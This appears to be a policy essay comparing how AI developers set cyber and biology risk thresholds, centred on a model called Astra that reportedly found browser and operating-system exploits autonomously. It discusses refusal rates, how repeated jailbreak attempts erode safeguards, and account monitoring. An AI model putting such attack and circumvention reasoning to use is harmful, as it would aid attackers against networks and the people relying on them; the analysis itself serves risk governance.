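On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments, but gives no scores. The company immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It classified the model as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

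OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts set Astra to attack a widely used web browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. In both cases it used previously unknown flaws.

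Irregular's tests for OpenAI had more mixed results. On challenges that use real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One of the two routes to Critical requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes its experts' tests on only a browser and an operating system, and names neither, so outsiders can't easily check whether the exploits affected "many" systems or whether those systems were "hardened". The AI Security Institute's later tests on Zero Energy independently supported the decision.

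Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming both models have the same price per token. Since the Critical level does not depend on cost, this saving alone would not have changed the classification. A criminal who carries out ordinary attacks might still care more about the saving than about the browser exploit.

### Arguments for a ceiling threshold

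OpenAI defends its higher threshold by arguing that nobody has prepared for a new attack. Its framework describes novel operations as generally the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Lukošiūtė and Swanda similarly argue that existing defences were not designed to stop new attacks. Amazon and Microsoft also set their cyber thresholds mainly by what attackers could do that they couldn't do before. As quoted by Jackson and colleagues, Amazon's threshold depends on whether a moderately skilled person could find valuable new flaws and automate their use, and Microsoft's depends on whether people with low to medium skill could carry out highly disruptive attacks.

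But attacks through known flaws can also do great damage. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in losses even though Microsoft had already released a fix for the main flaw it used. Supporters of a ceiling threshold can reply that a similar attack through an unknown flaw might have been far worse, because no organisation would have had a fix to install.

They also argue that severe harm may need only one attack. The scenarios OpenAI considered for Astra include a self-spreading exploit in a widely used system and a breach of international financial systems that costs many billions of dollars. If one such attack is enough, waiting until attacks become frequent makes little sense.

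OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is a difficulty for this argument. It would take 20 attacks as costly as NotPetya to reach $200 billion. The reply is that a threshold is meant to prevent harm on a scale that hasn't happened yet, so the lack of an example proves little.

A ceiling is also easier to test, at least when the model has the ability in question. If a model breaks into an up-to-date browser, it has shown that it can, and nobody needs to know what a human expert would have charged. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, which is why OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" High for one model and Critical for another. Treating a model as over the threshold when its ability can't be ruled out is cautious, but it makes the threshold less precise than its wording suggests.

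### Arguments for a cost threshold

Irregular makes the most direct case for paying attention to cost. It argues that early evaluations had an "autonomy-first bias", meaning they concentrated on whether a model could carry out a whole intrusion by itself. Most attackers don't need a model that can do this. If a model does the scarce expert's part and a person does the rest, the attack becomes cheaper, even though the model would fail a test that required it to complete the attack alone. Irregular wants evaluators to measure whether a model speeds up the real steps of an attack.

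Irregular sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported this pattern in autumn 2026, when AI-assisted attacks rose without using any new kind of weakness.

Ordinary attacks could also add up to severe harm. By GovAI's central estimate of the global cost of cybercrime, a 40% rise would add $200 billion a year, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm even if attackers used no new methods. At the low end of GovAI's range, cybercrime would have to triple to add that much.

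A ceiling test could miss all of this, just as the two Astra models' perfect scores on Zero Energy don't show the fall in cost from one model to the next.

The main objection is that making attacks cheaper doesn't always lead to more attacks, and more attacks don't always cause more harm. Ransomware gangs' income, for example, stayed flat in 2025 although they claimed many more victims. A 40% increase in attacks would do 40% more damage only if the extra victims lost as much as the existing ones. The objection is weaker than the income figures suggest, though, because victims can lose far more than the criminals earn.

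Another problem is that almost any useful model lowers costs. A better coding assistant saves time for everyone, including people who write malware, so a low threshold would cover nearly every new model. OpenAI's old Medium level had this weakness, and OpenAI dropped it because it didn't affect how the company ran its safety work. Google's tenfold threshold was high enough to avoid the problem, but Google dropped it too. A company could apply a high threshold only to bottlenecks, but it would still need to know what resources those stages require without AI.

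One could also argue, in line with OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, that society has time to respond to harm that builds up gradually. That depends on how fast the harm grows compared with how fast society adapts. Models' hacking abilities have improved greatly within months, so an organisation that takes several months to install an update may not adapt fast enough.

### Arguments for an expected-harm threshold

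Google already defines its cyber threshold by expected harm, and Jackson and colleagues want developers to move toward this approach. They object that most companies' thresholds are not based on specific threat models, and argue that a threshold should be quantitative so that people know when they are approaching it. They propose a method for setting thresholds rather than a particular limit, and apply it to phishing, which is a useful test case because AI can make phishing more common and more persuasive without creating any new kind of attack.

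Meta takes a related approach, defining its cyber thresholds by outcomes. Jackson and colleagues give large-scale fraud as one example. A model could therefore cross Meta's threshold by causing enough of a familiar crime, but only if someone could predict that it would cause that much.

An expected-harm threshold covers both kinds of uplift, but it depends on estimates that may be badly wrong. For example, SaferAI's human and simulated experts could differ more than tenfold in their estimates of the increase in total harm. A company that wanted to release a model could choose the lower estimate.

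Capability thresholds involve this uncertainty too. When OpenAI placed the High level at automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, it must have had some view of how much harm would follow, but it published no estimate. In principle, an expected-harm threshold opens that view to criticism, but Google gets little of this benefit at present because it doesn't publish its estimates either.

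The rule for handling uncertainty may matter as much as the estimate. Suppose the limit on added harm is $200 billion, and experts think a model would add between $20 billion and $400 billion, most likely $80 billion (invented figures). A company that goes by the most likely value would release the model, but one that requires strong evidence that the harm would stay below the limit would not. OpenAI already applies the stricter kind of rule to capabilities when it treats a model as High because it can't rule out that the model is High.

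### What to compare a model with

Every argument about uplift also depends on the baseline. Some companies measure uplift against a world without advanced AI, and others against whatever is already available.

| Company | Baseline | If a rival has released a similar model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for help to novices in biology and chemistry | The level stays the same, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards under certain conditions |
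| Google | A world without generative AI, for all misuse thresholds | The level stays the same, but the rival's model counts in the release decision |
| Amazon | Other publicly available research or tools | The new model may not reach the threshold at all |

OpenAI's and Google's baselines sound alike but could lead to different estimates of uplift. Suppose someone published a hacking tool in 2024, made without AI, that halved the cost of an attack. Against OpenAI's 2021 baseline, that saving would look like part of AI's effect. Google's baseline would include the tool, since it would exist in a world without generative AI. But nobody can observe a version of 2026 without generative AI, while there are records of what attacks cost in 2021. Even a control group without AI becomes less realistic as more people use AI for ordinary work.

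OpenAI names no baseline year for cyber. A model reaches High if it removes "existing" bottlenecks. OpenAI seems to count bottlenecks that an earlier model has already removed, because it went on classifying later models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A stricter reading of "existing" would exclude those bottlenecks.

### How small reductions add up

A baseline that moves with each new release can hide a large fall in cost. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 without AI, and each new model makes it 20% cheaper than the best model already available. (All these numbers are invented.) After *n* releases, the attack costs

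$10,000 × 0.8ⁿ

| Releases | Cost of the attack | Fall since the last release | Fall since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | $4,096 | 20% | 59% |
| 8 | $1,678 | 20% | 83% |
| 10 | $1,074 | 20% | 89% |

Suppose an attempt costs $10,000 and each new model release cuts that cost by 20%. A company that acts only when a model halves the cost will never act if it compares each new model with the best one already available. If it uses a fixed baseline instead, it will act at the fourth release. By the tenth, a group with $100,000 a year can make 93 attempts a year instead of 10.

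A moving baseline can also hide ceiling-raising uplift. The eighth release is the first that lets a person with $2,000 afford the attack, but a test comparing it with the seventh would show only a modest saving.

Companies run the same risk when they compare new models with their own earlier ones. To guard against it, Google sensibly decides whether an updated model needs a full assessment by comparing it with the last version that had one, not with the most recent version. Several small updates can therefore add up to a change large enough to require a new assessment.

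### Discounts for rivals' models

A reasonable argument for taking rival models into account is that if anyone can already download a model that does the same thing with fewer safeguards, withholding a new one protects nobody and denies it to defenders. Comparing each model to a fixed baseline can't show whether a new model adds risk, because once one model crosses the threshold, every similar model does too.

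Each company could use its competitors' behavior to justify weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. The last condition stops OpenAI from dropping to a careless rival's level of protection, but still lets it fall to just above that level. The first condition may be easy to meet then, because the rival has already raised the overall risk.

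Google attaches no comparable conditions when it takes rivals' models into account. It can also lower the security it recommends for a model if similar models with weaker security are already public.

Google's and OpenAI's rules have an advantage over Amazon's wording because they separate the total danger AI has added, compared with a world without AI, from the difference a single release would make, compared with rivals. The total matters to anyone who has to defend a network.

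### Whether biology needs a different answer

The case for a ceiling threshold is stronger in biology. An infectious agent can spread from a single release, and society can't protect itself with the equivalent of a software update. Google cites the difficulty of building defences against some of these weapons when it explains its security recommendations.

Giving more people the ability to cause harm is also more worrying than lowering the cost for people who already have it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people can make a certain weapon and that each year one in a million people with the ability tries to use it. That would mean an average of one attempt a century. If AI halved the cost and each person tried twice as often, there would be one every 50 years. If AI instead gave the ability to 10 million people, there would be ten a year. A threshold based on help to novices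 tracks the larger change, although a novice with good advice may still lack equipment, materials or practical skill.

The strongest models seem to be in a similar position on biology. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. OpenAI rates Astra High in biology but not Critical. In cyber, however, OpenAI thinks Astra has passed the company's highest threshold.

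The claim that a ceiling is easier to test is much less convincing in biology. OpenAI could let Astra attack a real browser in a laboratory, but nobody can safely ask a model to make a real pathogen. OpenAI instead uses four harmless tasks as stand-ins for the Critical level, such as predicting how a small change to a protein affects what it does. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four. OpenAI had difficulty choosing pass marks for three of them and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

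Refusals also make these scores harder to interpret. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly. When OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the experts' 80%. The model's true ability could lie anywhere between the two figures.

Cyber probably needs more than one kind of threshold. An attack that spreads by itself or shuts down a power grid resembles the biological case, because one success could cause severe harm. Ordinary cybercrime is frequent enough that incidents can be counted, each one does limited damage, and victims can usually recover, so defenders learn more from changes in cost and volume.

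### Safeguards for each kind of uplift

A safeguard that works well against cheaper attacks may do little against a catastrophic one. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to get harmful help from a model and a safeguard blocks 99% of them. If each success leads to one ordinary crime, the safeguard has prevented 990 crimes out of 1,000. If one success is enough for a catastrophe, the safeguard has hardly helped, because the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

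1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰

or more than 99.99%, assuming the attempts are independent.

Developers should therefore measure safeguards differently for the two kinds of uplift. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of difficult cyber tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An average like this helps in assessing cost-lowering uplift because it shows how much more often an attacker will fail. OpenAI also uses a measure better suited to ceiling-raising uplift, in which the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and the model passes only if it resists them all. At a 91.5% refusal rate, someone with 20 independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of at least one success. In practice, OpenAI has other protections too, and repeated attempts may alert its monitors.

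Monitoring accounts suits cost-lowering uplift because the harm depends on volume. A company can let some suspicious requests through, notice a pattern and ban the customer before they do much harm. OpenAI describes the aim as catching malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". The identity checks for heavy users of GPT-5.3-Codex work similarly, since someone attacking thousands of targets has to use the model heavily.

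For ceiling-raising uplift, the company has to act earlier, because banning the customer after one successful attack may be too late. It can restrict the most dangerous abilities to people it has vetted, and give defenders time to fix flaws before anyone else can look for them. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested Astra on requests for exploits that demonstrate a flaw, it completed 2.4% under its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

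Restricting access to a model hurts defenders who don't qualify. A small firm's only security specialist may need the same help as an expert at a large company but have more trouble getting approval. Restricting access is easier to justify when a model could enable a catastrophe than when it only makes common attacks cheaper, because in the second case part of the problem is that small firms need a cheap defence.

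The organisations under attack have to take some measures themselves. Irregular advises them to stop an intruder who gets into one part of a network from reaching the rest, and to use AI to keep such protections in place as their systems change. This helps against both kinds of uplift because it limits the damage from new exploits and from repeated use of familiar ones.

A developer loses most of its options once it publishes a model for anyone to download, so the decision whether to publish is the last effective safeguard against either kind of uplift. Google allows open release even above its thresholds if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.
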